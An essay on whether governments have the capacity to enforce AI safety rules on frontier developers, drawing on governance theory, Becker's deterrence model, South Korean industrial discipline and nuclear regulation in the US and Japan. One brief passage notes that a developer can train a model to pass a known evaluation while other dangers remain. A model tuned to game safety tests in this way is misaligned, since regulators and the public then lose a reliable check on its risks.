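# State capacity for enforcing AI safety rules on industry

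## What state capacity is and what enforcing a safety rule takes

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what it has decided. Political scientists and sociologists use the term to explain why some governments collect the taxes they levy and stop the practices they forbid, while others with similar laws do neither. It has become a practical concern for artificial intelligence (AI) because many governments want a strong AI industry but also want it to obey safety rules, which takes companies time and money. A government can pass such a rule with a vote or a signature, but getting a large and technically advanced company to follow it takes inspectors, tests, courts and a willingness to use them. States differ a good deal in how much of this they have.

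### Capacity, will, legal authority and regime

Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He is concerned with how well officials carry out the wishes of those they answer to, whatever those wishes are, so an authoritarian government can be well run and a democracy badly run. His earlier article in The American Interest, *What Is Governance* (2012), gives the example of Singapore and Zimbabwe, neither of which he counts as a democracy and which differ widely in the quality of their government. He leaves democracy out of the definition because including it would make it impossible to test whether democracy improves government. The same caution applies to AI, where both democracies and one-party China are trying to impose binding rules on their companies.

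A state may also have the capacity to enforce a law but lack the will. The United States raised far more in tax during the two World Wars than in peacetime, and Fukuyama takes this as evidence that the peacetime level reflects a choice about the size of government, not a limit on what the tax authorities could collect. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, defines forbearance as intentional and revocable government leniency towards violations of the law. She distinguishes it from weak enforcement, where the state is unable to enforce the law, and from legalisation, where the state has permanently given up the right to enforce it. Her example is President Barack Obama's suspension in 2012 of deportations of young immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children. The law required deportation and the immigration authorities had the budget and the agents to carry it out, but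 the President chose not to proceed.

The number of deportations alone does not show whether an agency lacks agents or has chosen not to enforce the law. The remedies differ, since hiring more inspectors does nothing if the government does not want to inspect. The two are hard to tell apart because, as Holland (2016) notes in *Forbearance*, a government can withhold staff and money in order not to enforce. A tiny AI safety office could therefore be a sign of inability or unwillingness. *Forbearance* offers methods for separating politicians who are unable to enforce from those who are unwilling.

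Legal authority is also separate from capacity. An agency may have a laboratory and good scientists but no statute that obliges a company to let them in, or it may have the statute but no scientists. Enforcement needs capacity, authority and will, so the steps below include all three.

Scholars disagree about how to recognise state capacity. Lindvall and Teorell (2017) define it as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends, and they trace it to money, human capital and information. Fukuyama distrusts results as a measure because two states with equal regulatory capacity could get unequal results if one society is better organised to resist. Lindvall and Teorell's definition would count that resistance as lower state capacity, whereas Fukuyama would treat it as a separate fact about the society. Their definition is more relevant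 to enforcing rules against a handful of powerful companies, since an agency that could discipline only small firms would lack the capacity needed. Fukuyama's approach is the better guide to what a government can change, which is the staff, budget and professional standards of its own agencies. He also warns against treating capacity as one quantity for a whole state. Brazil, for example, has what observers call islands of excellence among its federal agencies, which a national average would hide. Similarly, a country with an excellent tax office may have nobody who can test an AI model.

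### Despotic and infrastructural power

Much of this discussion goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann, whose *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. The Chinese emperor had a great deal of it, since in principle he owned the whole of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is taxing income at source, which he says no state could do before about 1850. The emperor could enforce his orders only on people within his reach, while a modern tax office reaches nearly everyone, though it cannot do as it wishes with them.

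Mann distinguishes four types of state, because a state can be high or low on either dimension. The medieval European state was low on both. The Roman Empire had much despotic power but little infrastructural power, while present-day capitalist democracies have little despotic power and much infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended to be high on both. Mann suspects, though, that they gave up some infrastructural reach for their despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

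Enforcing an AI safety rule depends mainly on infrastructural power. A ruler with despotic power could order a company to stop training a model, but would still need people able to find out whether it had stopped. Mann writes, however, that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. A state's ability to tax a nurse's wages easily is therefore poor evidence of its ability to enforce a rule on a company whose investors, customers and technology the government values.

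### Promoting an industry and regulating it

Governments often intervene to support or steer industries they value. Industrial policy is deliberate state action to build up or steer a chosen industry through credit, subsidy, purchasing, trade rules or ownership. It includes a grant towards a chip factory but not a general cut in company tax, which does not target a particular industry.

A developmental state makes industrial growth its top priority and has a bureaucracy that can direct firms towards it. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson based the concept on Japan and its Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which guided private companies into industries its officials had picked.

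Johnson contrasted this with the regulatory state, using the United States as his example. A regulatory state works mainly through agencies that set and enforce standards of conduct to protect the public from harms such as monopoly pricing. It largely leaves the choice of industries to the market.

A government that subsidises AI companies and also tests their products may benefit from doing both, because officials who hand out money learn how the industry runs and can withhold it. These officials need what Peter Evans calls embedded autonomy, which means that a bureaucracy is close enough to firms to know them and independent enough to refuse them. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry steadily shifts regulation towards its own interest.

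### The six enforcement steps

The firms at issue are mostly frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They train and run their models on large amounts of compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers or governments check whether a model is dangerous by running model evaluations, which are structured tests of the capabilities and tendencies that affect its risks.

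One possible safety rule would bar a developer from releasing a model that could give serious help in making a biological weapon until the model's safeguards pass a test. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filters that block its answers. To enforce the rule, a state needs six things, the first of which is authority. A law must cover the company and the act, name the agency in charge, and let that agency require the test before release. It must also define release, including whether it covers offering a paid service, publishing a file that anyone can download, or using the model inside the company. Without this authority, the agency depends on the company's cooperation, which the company can withdraw if the tests go badly, and the agency's findings are only advice.

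Officials next need access to the model. They have to learn about it early enough to act, so companies need a duty to notify them. Officials also need a secure way to run the model, and probably a version with the safeguards switched off, because testers can learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. Without access, the agency has only the company's description of its own product, and it will miss any company that reports nothing.

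Assessment means turning access into a finding, and the example rule calls for two findings. Biologists who know which parts of weapon-making are hard, working with testers who can draw out the model's best performance, must judge whether the model could give serious help. People who are good at breaking safeguards must judge whether the safeguards hold. Both findings need a threshold, because someone has to decide what level counts as "serious" or as a "pass". Mann lists weights and measures among the techniques that have helped states to penetrate social life, and an accepted test of dangerous capability would play a similar part. He also observes that such techniques never belong to the state alone, and in AI the companies may well have the better instruments. An agency that has the information but cannot assess it can either approve everything or block a model on a hunch and risk losing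 in court.

Then a particular official has to decide, by a deadline and on incomplete evidence, that the model may not be released. The state needs a procedure for this and someone whose career does not depend on pleasing the company or the minister who is courting it. Even when the law, the access and the science are all in good order, the state may lack the will to act on the finding, and the release goes ahead. From outside this looks like weak capacity, but it is what Holland calls forbearance, because the state could have enforced the rule and chose not to.

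If the agency refuses and the company releases the model anyway, the state needs a sanction that hurts, such as a fine, an order to withdraw the product or the loss of government contracts, and courts that will uphold it. An order to withdraw can still limit the harm if the model runs only on the company's own computers. If the company has published the model as a file, no order will bring back the copies, so the sanction can work only as a threat made before the release. Without a credible sanction, the company can ignore the refusal, and other developers will notice.

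The last step is persistence, the ability to keep doing all this. Developers revise their models after release, outsiders find new ways around the safeguards, expert staff leave for better pay, and governments change. The agency therefore needs a stable budget, good records and the right to retest models. Otherwise, its certificate describes a model that people no longer use, and the company learns that it has to comply only for a short time.

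Strength at one step cannot make up for the absence of another for long. A generous voluntary agreement may substitute for authority for a while, but a severe sanction is useless against a breach that nobody has found. Some failures are also easier to see than others. When an agency refuses a release and the company ignores it, everyone can see the problem. Failures of access or assessment tend to go unnoticed because the official record will show no violations.

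### When a firm obeys

The steps describe what the state does. What the firm does in return depends partly on a calculation, which economists usually trace to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant the analysis to cover all violations, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. Adapted to a firm under a safety rule, it gives the compliance condition. A self-interested firm obeys when

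p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the state detects a breach, q the chance that a sanction follows detection, L the loss that the sanction causes the firm, and C the cost of obeying. C includes the price of the tests and also the sales and the lead over competitors that the firm loses by waiting. Becker uses a single probability, that of conviction. Splitting it separates two kinds of state failure: access and assessment mostly determine p, while q depends on authority, decision and the courts.

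To illustrate the condition with invented figures, suppose that obeying the rule costs a developer $30 million and that its only loss from breaking the rule is a fine, currently $200 million.

| Case | p | q | L | Expected loss | Does the firm obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | $200m | $10m | No |
| Fine doubled | 10% | 50% | $400m | $20m | No |
| Fine doubled, courts more reluctant | 10% | 30% | $400m | $12m | No |
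| Detection raised to 40% | 40% | 50% | $200m | $40m | Yes |

The firm is still better off disobeying if the fine doubles, but it complies if detection rises to 40%. That rise quadruples detection, however, and quadrupling the fine to $800 million would also have given an expected loss of $40 million. Becker shows that raising the chance of punishment or its size by the same percentage deters a risk-neutral offender equally. An offender who likes risk responds more to the chance of conviction, while one who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the punishment. People with judicial experience commonly say that the chance matters more, and Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in the United States that mostly agree. These estimates cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how AI companies would respond.

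Becker's model contains an argument for relying on fines. Catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of detection and an enormous fine. But Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. In the third row of the table, this effect lowers q and cancels most of the gain from the larger fine. A fine also cannot take more than the firm has. For the biological weapons rule, a stronger reason to spend on detection is that officials who find the problem before release can stop the release, whereas a fine comes afterward, when the help may already have reached someone who wanted it. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it covers only the firm's incentives.

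Firms also obey for reasons other than fear of the state. The people who run a company may believe that the rule is right and follow it at a loss. Becker includes willingness to break the law in a catch-all variable, and he notes that if people were more law-abiding, there would be fewer offences at the same level of punishment. A firm may also obey to protect its reputation, because if somebody discovers a violation and it causes a scandal, customers may leave and engineers may resign even if no official acts.

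The condition describes a firm that knows it is breaking the rule, but a firm can also break it by mistake. A developer may test its safeguards in good faith, conclude that they hold, and be wrong. A larger fine might make it check more carefully, but won't help if nobody has yet devised a test that would reveal the problem. The state has to rely on assessors who can find what the company's own people missed.

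## How states make firms meet conditions in return for support

Besides fining firms that break rules, a government can withdraw support from firms that fail to meet the conditions attached to it, a practice called discipline. The developmental states of East Asia used discipline to make private companies produce and export more, and South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s is the classic case.

### Credit and export targets in South Korea

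In *Asia's Next Giant*, the economist Alice Amsden (1989) asked why South Korea had grown so much faster than countries such as India and Turkey, whose governments also subsidised industry. She argued that the Korean government demanded performance in exchange for its subsidies, while the other governments mostly gave theirs away.

South Korea's system began with state control of credit. Army officers seized power in 1961 and nationalised the banks five months later. The new government, under General Park Chung Hee, also began to guarantee foreign loans to Korean companies, so a company that wanted long-term capital had to get it through the state. Long-term loans to favoured firms often carried interest rates below inflation. K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development, reports that between 1966 and 1972 the interest rate on export credit was up to 17 percentage points below the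 general rate.

In return, firms had to export. Officials set a national target each year by adding up individual firms' forecasts, and firms also had their own targets. A company that wanted regular access to subsidised long-term loans had to sell abroad, even if the government had brought it into an industry to replace imports. However, officials gave some of these industries years to start exporting.

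President Park then chaired monthly meetings where officials and business representatives compared South Korea's exports with the targets and worked out what had gone wrong. The meetings began in 1965 and continued for 15 years, according to The National's *Hands-on approach that quickly took Korea from poverty to prosperity*, which describes the room falling silent when Park asked why a target had not been met. Ministers also attended, so a missed target embarrassed the officials responsible as well as the firm.

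The Korean government gave firms that did well licences to expand or to enter more profitable industries, and it refused to rescue some of those that did badly. Shinjin, for example, had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s. When Shinjin went bankrupt in the 1970s, the government, as its banker, transferred its holdings to Daewoo Motors. Because the country kept the factories, the state lost little by punishing the owner in this way.

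These cases are weaker evidence of discipline than they appear. Most of the failed firms that Amsden names had already gone bankrupt, so the government was declining to rescue them rather than cutting off healthy firms for missing targets. Politics also affected who gained. When the largest cement producer failed, its plants went to a business group owned by an elder of the ruling party. Amsden thinks the government had bailed out most of its friends at least once.

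Her better evidence is the pressure to export, which nearly all large firms faced, however good their connections. In a survey of 105 exporters, firms credited the export targets with faster growth in production in 37% of the answers for 1976, and named some harm, such as lower profits, unprofitable exports or sales diverted from the home market, in 53%. The firms exported anyway, and the government made up for their losses by keeping out imports, which let the firms charge more at home. They would not have complained so much about targets they would have met without pressure.

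Exports may have grown for other reasons. *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* emphasises the currency reform, which the United States pressed for by withholding aid. Exports rose from about 1% of national output in 1960 to more than 10% by the end of the decade. Amsden's figures give some support to each explanation. The official price of a dollar rose from 62.5 won in 1960 to 130 won in 1962, yet manufactured exports grew only from $4.1 million to $9.6 million. In 1963 the official rate stayed the same, subsidies to exporters rose, and manufactured exports reached $38.6 million. They reached $106.4 million in 1965, but the government had devalued the currency again by then. The subsidies probably mattered, but these few years cannot show how much, let alone how much of their effect came from the threat of losing them.

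### What the heavy-industry drive shows

From 1973 to 1979 the Korean government shifted its support towards heavy and chemical industries such as steel, shipbuilding and machinery. Amsden reports that heavy industry's share of manufacturing output rose from 40% in 1971 to 56% in 1980. Korea's total debt rose from $4.3 billion to $20.5 billion while the policy ran, but was about a third of national output at both the start and the end. These figures do not show that the policy caused the growth, since heavy industry might have expanded without it.

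*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) uses newly assembled data to study how Korean industries changed after the government introduced policies to support some of them, and again after it ended those policies. The targeted industries expanded, and Korea gained a comparative advantage in them. Lane also traces the effects through the input-output network, the record of which industries buy from which, and finds that industries that used the targeted industries' products gained too. The benefits lasted after the support ended.

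This is stronger evidence than the national totals that the drive changed what Korea produced. It is little evidence of the effect of discipline, because Lane compares industries by how far the policies reached them. Targeted industries received cheap credit and pressure to perform together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. To isolate the effect of discipline, a researcher would need to compare firms that received the same support, some on strict terms and others on lenient ones. The study also measures industrial development, so it offers no evidence on whether the firms obeyed rules that hindered their growth.

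### Embedded autonomy

Officials who attach conditions to loans need to be close to firms but independent of them. In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) attributes this independence, or "autonomy", to how the bureaucracy is organised. If it recruits on merit and rewards long careers, its officials have reason to pursue its aims instead of selling favours. He attributes closeness, or "embeddedness", to regular channels through which officials and firms negotiate goals and policies.

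Evans argues that officials need both autonomy and connections to firms. Autonomous officials without connections lack information and cannot count on private firms to carry out their plans, while connected officials without a strong organisation behind them cannot act independently of the interests of the firms they deal with. If credit depends on meeting a target, isolated officials might set one that no firm could reach, or one that every firm would have reached anyway. Officials who had only their connections might know what target to set but waive it whenever a firm complained.

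Evans compared the computer industries of Korea, Brazil and India in the 1970s and 1980s, drawing largely on interviews with dozens of current and former officials. All three governments began by protecting local firms from foreign competition, and each country developed a real industry. Brazilian companies became good at automating banks and Indian ones at software, while Korean business groups competed with the world's leading makers of memory chips.

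Korea went furthest, and Evans credits both what its officials did and the kind of state they worked in. The Korean state had already helped create firms with broad industrial experience, so it could concentrate on prodding and assisting them as technology changed. Brazil and India, which had only partial embedded autonomy, put more effort into restrictive rules and state-owned computer manufacturers. This hurt them politically and left them with less capacity to help private firms.

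Evans judges the state by the growth of an industry, so he counts these restrictive rules mainly as a drain on the state. A safety rule, however, is meant to restrict what firms do. His comparison is still a warning that officials who are busy with one kind of restriction have less time for another. It does not show that a state good at pushing firms to grow would be equally good at stopping them from doing something profitable. The three countries also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much of Korea's lead came from its bureaucracy and how much from the firms it started with.

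Evans also found that success could weaken the state's hold over firms. Once the local computer firms that the state had helped to create were strong enough to attract partners such as IBM, they could get technology and market access from those partners and depended less on the government's protection. Evans concluded that states would have to rebuild their relations with society, and he pursued this idea in later work on civil society.

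### The political defeat of discipline in India

Vivek Chibber's *Locked in Place* (2003) compares India with Korea and concludes that building a better civil service, the first step Evans's argument might suggest, would not have been enough. India began an ambitious programme of state-led industrialisation in the 1950s, but its government never gained the power to hold firms to the plan. Chibber argues from archival records that the reaction of Indian business was decisive. According to Vanaik's summary in *Myths of the Permit Raj*, both countries had inherited capable bureaucracies that economic elites did not control, but Indian industrialists prevented their state from setting up the means to discipline them. Korea was able to create an Economic Planning Board that gave the rest of the administration a common direction.

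In Chibber's account, business in both countries was acting rationally. Korean companies were trying to sell abroad, and a review of the book in the Marxists Internet Archive explains that they accepted discipline because they needed the state's coordination to take full advantage of exporting. Indian companies had no comparable opportunity abroad, and the foreign firms that came to India mostly wanted a share of its domestic market. A company with a protected home market can profit from the protection whether or not it performs well, so it has every reason to accept the state's support and resist any condition as an added burden.

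Amsden also attributes the difference to power rather than the ability of officials, but she argues that the Korean state could impose discipline because business was weak. Korea had no independent financiers, land reform had removed the great landowners, and companies depended on the state for money. Chibber gives much more weight to the companies' consent. The export survey fits either account. The complaints suggest coercion, but a firm may dislike its own target and still want a system that brings it cheap credit and foreign customers.

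Scholars also disagree about the Indian civil service. Evans places India between the predatory states, whose officials live off society, and the developmental ones, so he would not accept that its bureaucracy had all the qualities Korea's did. If he is right, India is a weaker test of whether a good bureaucracy is enough. Comparing two countries as different as India and Korea is unlikely to settle the matter. But Chibber's evidence makes it hard to argue that officials can design discipline by themselves, since the firms they want to discipline may be able to stop them.

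It is also uncertain how much the Korean system depended on dictatorship. A 1960s law punished anyone who illegally transferred $1 million or more abroad with at least ten years in prison, and allowed the death penalty. Few democracies would threaten investors with such penalties. Amsden leaves open whether a democracy could have taken such strong economic measures, although she thinks the experience of Japan and parts of Europe suggests it could.

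### What makes a condition enforceable

In 2023, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik published a taxonomy of the conditions that governments attach to industrial support. They sort conditions by the behaviour the government wants from the firm, whether the terms are fixed or negotiable, how the two sides share risks and rewards, and whether there are measurable criteria for monitoring. A condition can be ambitious but lack criteria that officials can check.

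Enforcement first requires a measurable target. Officials can tell from export figures that a firm has fallen short, even when its owner is a friend of the president. Amsden thinks this is one reason the favoured business groups performed well despite the corruption around them. If the condition had been to "contribute to national development", every firm could have claimed to meet it.

The threat to withdraw support must also be credible. In Korea the government usually allowed at least two firms into an industry, so it could let one fail without losing the industry. It was less successful with businessmen accused of profiteering after the 1961 coup. They avoided prosecution by agreeing to set up companies in basic industries and donate the shares to the state, but they rarely handed the shares over. Amsden does not say why, but the government needed these men to industrialise the country,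 so prosecuting them would have set back its own plans.

Finally, the firm must still need the support. A government keeps its leverage over a firm whose loan comes up for renewal every year, but loses it once it has paid a grant in full, unless it can recover the money. Its leverage also weakens as the firm finds other sources of money or technology, as the computer companies Evans studied did.

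The compliance condition can include all this if the loss L becomes the loss of support. Let W be the value to the firm of the support it would lose, minus the value of whatever it could get elsewhere. The firm then meets the condition when

p × q × W > C

Suppose a firm has a $1 billion loan at 17 percentage points below the rate it would otherwise pay, the largest gap that Korean exporters enjoyed, and that meeting its export target costs $30 million a year. The loan saves the firm $170 million a year. Customs records would almost certainly reveal a failure to meet the target, so the chance of detection, p, is close to 1. If the government then withdraws the loan half the time, the expected loss is $85 million and the firm exports. But if another bank offers a loan at only 3 points above the subsidised rate, the value of the support to the firm, W, falls to $30 million. The expected loss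 falls to $15 million, so the firm will ignore the target even though the government's offer has not changed.

Withdrawing support can make q higher than a fine would, because an official who declines to renew a loan may not have to prove a violation in court. That discretion also makes it easy for the official to renew a loan as a favour.

### From exports to safety

Korean officials could count exports as they crossed the border. Foreign buyers paid for them with their own money and had no reason to overrate the Korean firms. Buyers also checked things the target left out, such as quality, so a firm selling goods that did not work would lose customers and eventually miss its target. Hardly any answers in the exporters' survey mentioned worse quality.

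A year without a serious accident is very little evidence that a firm is careful, because serious accidents are rare even at careless firms. Suppose that a careful firm has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one 5%. After ten years, the careless firm still has a 60% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the careful one. It would take about 73 clean years for the record to become 20 times as likely for the careful firm as for the careless one. Officials who met each month to review the number of disasters would nearly always find none, even if the firm were careless.

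This lowers p in the compliance condition. If officials detect only 10% of breaches of a safety condition and withdraw the loan in half of those cases, a firm that breaks the condition can expect to lose $8.5 million, even if the loan is worth the full $170 million. If the condition costs $30 million to meet, the firm would lose more by meeting it than by breaking it, although the same loan was more than enough to secure the exports. To offset the poor detection, the support would have to be worth more than $600 million a year to the firm.

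Officials can instead make support conditional on actions they can count. To keep its support, a frontier developer might have to complete a particular model evaluation before each release, let government testers use the model, or report serious incidents within a few days. This part of the Korean method does transfer, because officials could check these conditions every month and withdraw support from a developer that missed them without waiting for an accident.

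Attaching conditions to support works only as far as the required conduct makes the model safer. The Korean government tied its support to exports, which were close to what it wanted because they brought in the foreign currency it needed. A passed evaluation is only a sign of safety, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test while leaving other dangers in place. Customers are unlikely to correct this as foreign buyers did when they rejected bad Korean goods, because the people harmed by a biological weapon made with the model's help would not have bought anything from the developer.

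If a state cuts support to AI developers for reporting many incidents, they will report fewer, whether or not fewer occur. Conditions based on exports did not have this problem, because a firm that hid its sales risked losing support. It is better to withdraw support from developers that fail to report incidents, but officials then need another way to find out about them.

A threat to withdraw support is also less credible when the condition concerns safety. The Korean government gave Shinjin's factories to Daewoo to get more cars out of them, so punishing Shinjin served the same purpose as supporting the industry. But an AI developer that breaks a safety condition may be the country's most successful one, and cutting off its compute or funding would slow the industry that the support was meant to build. Both the developer and the ministry would know this when they agreed on the condition.

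## Agencies that must both promote an industry and regulate it

A ministry that is building up an industry is reluctant to punish the industry's leading firm. This conflict is sharpest when one agency has a dual mandate to promote an industry and regulate its safety. The best-documented cases come from nuclear power. The United States and Japan each gave one body both duties and later separated them, Japan only after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident.

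### Why effort moves to the measurable task

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied an employer whose employee divides limited attention among several tasks. The employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. If the employer pays for measured results, the employee puts more effort into the tasks that produce them and neglects the rest. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the work well and their employees would respond strongly to a bonus.

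In an invented example, an official has ten units of effort to divide between processing licence applications and looking for hazards that could cause an accident. Each unit spent on applications yields one licence, worth 3 points to the public. The first five units spent on safety work prevent 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points of harm respectively, after which no hazards remain. The official's superiors can count licences but cannot see an accident that did not happen, so they give full credit for licences and notice only a fifth of the benefit of safety work.

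| Effort on licences | Effort on safety | Value to the public | Credit to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 42 | 27.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 46 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 42 | 18 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 6 |

The public benefits most when the official does four units of safety work, because a fifth is worth less than another licence. But the official gets the most credit for doing none, which leaves the public 16 points worse off. Superiors would have to notice more than 30% of the benefit of safety work for the official to gain by doing even one unit, and more than 75% for the official to gain by doing all four. A bonus for licences would raise both thresholds.

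Real inspectors may do safety work for its own sake, but the head of the agency decides how many of them to employ. A head who answers to a minister for the number of licences must choose how to split staff between licensing and safety work, just as the official in the model chose how to split hours. Under the model, it should help to have one official issue licences and another do safety work on a fixed salary, because the second official then has no better-rewarded task to turn to. Dividing the jobs does little good, however, if both officials still answer to a head whom the minister judges on licences.

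The legal scholar Eric Biber made a similar argument about American federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He predicted that agencies will do systematically worse on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them brings fewer rewards (quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide*, 2008). Both conditions matter, since an agency might pursue a vague goal well if it didn't conflict with the agency's other work. Nuclear safety meets both conditions because its benefits are hard to see and a newly found hazard can delay a licence or shut a plant.

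Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. He attributes this largely to programmes that required staff to both support and restrain the same people, which left staff less certain of the agency's priorities. However, Congress does not assign programmes at random. An agency may have many because its field is difficult, which weakens the comparison as evidence that splitting an agency would improve it.

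### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's monopoly on the technical data of atomic energy and made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of nuclear regulation, the Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three roles: continuing its weapons programme, promoting the private use of atomic energy, and protecting the public from its hazards.

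As companies built more and larger reactors in the late 1960s, engineers began to argue about emergency core cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if a pipe breaks and the cooling water is lost. The emergency system is supposed to flood the core before the fuel melts. Nobody had tried it on a full-size reactor, and in small-scale tests in Idaho, steam pressure kept much of the water from reaching the model core. Engineers disagreed about how far these tests applied to a real plant.

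The AEC held public hearings on its cooling rules between January 1972 and July 1973. Daniel Ford, who challenged the rules for the Union of Concerned Scientists, testified that he had expected to find no allies inside the nuclear establishment. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* quotes him as surprised by how many people at government laboratories held views far from the AEC's official position. Ford was a party to the dispute and may have overestimated his support. If he was right, the AEC already had people who could assess the danger, but their doubts were not affecting its decisions.

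The AEC announced new requirements for the cooling systems in December 1973, ending what the Department of Energy's 1983 history of the AEC describes as a two-year rulemaking. An agency with a dual mandate could still change a safety rule, but only after a long public dispute with outsiders.

By then many critics were calling the dual mandate a conflict of interest, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) summary of its first 50 years. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into two agencies, which both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC, with five commissioners, took over safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over developing energy technology and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

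After the split, the commissioners in charge of safety were no longer responsible for promoting the industry. The NRC also gained its own research office, so it could pay for experiments without asking the people developing reactors. But the President still chose the commissioners and their chair, the White House still proposed the budget, and many of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC.

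The accident record does not show whether the split made reactors safer. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Both accidents happened under the NRC, but the AEC had approved construction of both plants.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

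Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. METI succeeded the ministry that Chalmers Johnson had taken as his model of the developmental state.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators. The accident damaged three reactor cores and forced about 150,000 people to leave their homes. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed independent investigators, who interviewed 1,167 people and published their findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

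The investigators called the accident "manmade". NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power, but NISA made no rule about this risk and TEPCO built no protection against it. TEPCO also had to check its reactors against new earthquake guidelines by June 2009. It postponed the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority, and NISA let it. By the day of the earthquake, TEPCO had reinforced none of the three oldest reactors.

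NISA helped operators avoid a rule. Its officials told them they need not plan for a station blackout, in which a plant loses its electricity supply, because one was unlikely. The officials then asked the operators to write the report justifying this advice. NISA did not answer several requests for the evidence, and the Diet's investigators had to use their legal powers to get it.

The investigators described this as regulatory capture and blamed it partly on NISA's lack of expertise. They thought NISA's position inside METI made the problem worse but was not its only cause. Regulators and operators had both assured the public that the plants were safe, so a strict new rule would have looked like an admission that they were not. It might also have stopped reactors or helped opponents in court. This is an extreme case of the multitask problem, because everyone notices a stopped reactor immediately,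 but an official may go a whole career without a great tsunami.

Moving NISA out of METI may not have been enough, because another Japanese regulator protected the nuclear programme even though it had no industry ministry above it. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which oversaw NISA and made safety policy, belonged to the Cabinet Office, as World Nuclear News explains in *New Japanese regulator takes over*. In 1991 one of its panels let operators decide on their own measures against severe accidents. When the commission began to bring its disaster guidelines up to international standards in 2006, it worried that residents would become alarmed and oppose a project to use plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors.

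Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) ranks the regulator's independence as the most important structural reform, ahead of unified functions and transparency. The Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) attaches the NRA to the environment ministry. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint the chair and four commissioners, who serve five-year terms, and to dismiss any of them for misconduct or incapacity. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator or an industry association may be a commissioner, and the NRA must report to the Diet every year.

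These appointment rules cover five people in an organisation of more than a thousand. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by a group critical of nuclear power, objects that regulated companies and their subcontractors have lent staff to the NRA, including to its licensing departments. The group concedes that such staff are a small share of the total and may not work on matters involving their own company, but they will presumably return to that company later.

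The Diet's investigators had also asked for a no-return rule without exceptions, so that officials who left a promoting ministry to join the regulator could never go back. Such a rule removes a reason to please the ministry, but it does not keep former ministry officials out of the regulator. During a later debate about extending reactor lifetimes, former METI officials held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat, according to an editorial on RNA News, *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency*.

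That debate ended in 2023 with a new law. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the 60-year limit on a reactor's operation moved into an electricity law administered by METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Operators may now exclude from the 60 years any periods when a reactor stood idle for reasons METI accepts as beyond their control, which can include the time the NRA spent examining it. The NRA had said that it was not in a position to judge how long reactors should run. The change is defensible if the NRA can still close an unsafe reactor of any age, since a fixed number of years is a crude test of safety. But it gave METI a say over how long old reactors run without any amendment to the NRA's guarantees of independence.

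### What separation costs

Inspectors need some of the knowledge held by people who design and fund reactors, and a separate regulator has to hire experts or borrow them. A regulator with too few experts may end up delegating checks to the manufacturer, as American aviation officials did with Boeing. Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with two competing missions can do better than two separate agencies if the work needs coordination. AI may be such a case, because the same access to a model and some of the same tests can reveal both its uses and its dangers. But combining the two missions does not guarantee expertise, which NISA lacked even though it was part of METI.

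Separation may also reduce growth, because a regulator that gets credit only for safety neglects licensing. In the last row of the table, the official spends all ten units on safety and issues no licences. The public gets 30 points, the same as it got from the official who only issued licences.

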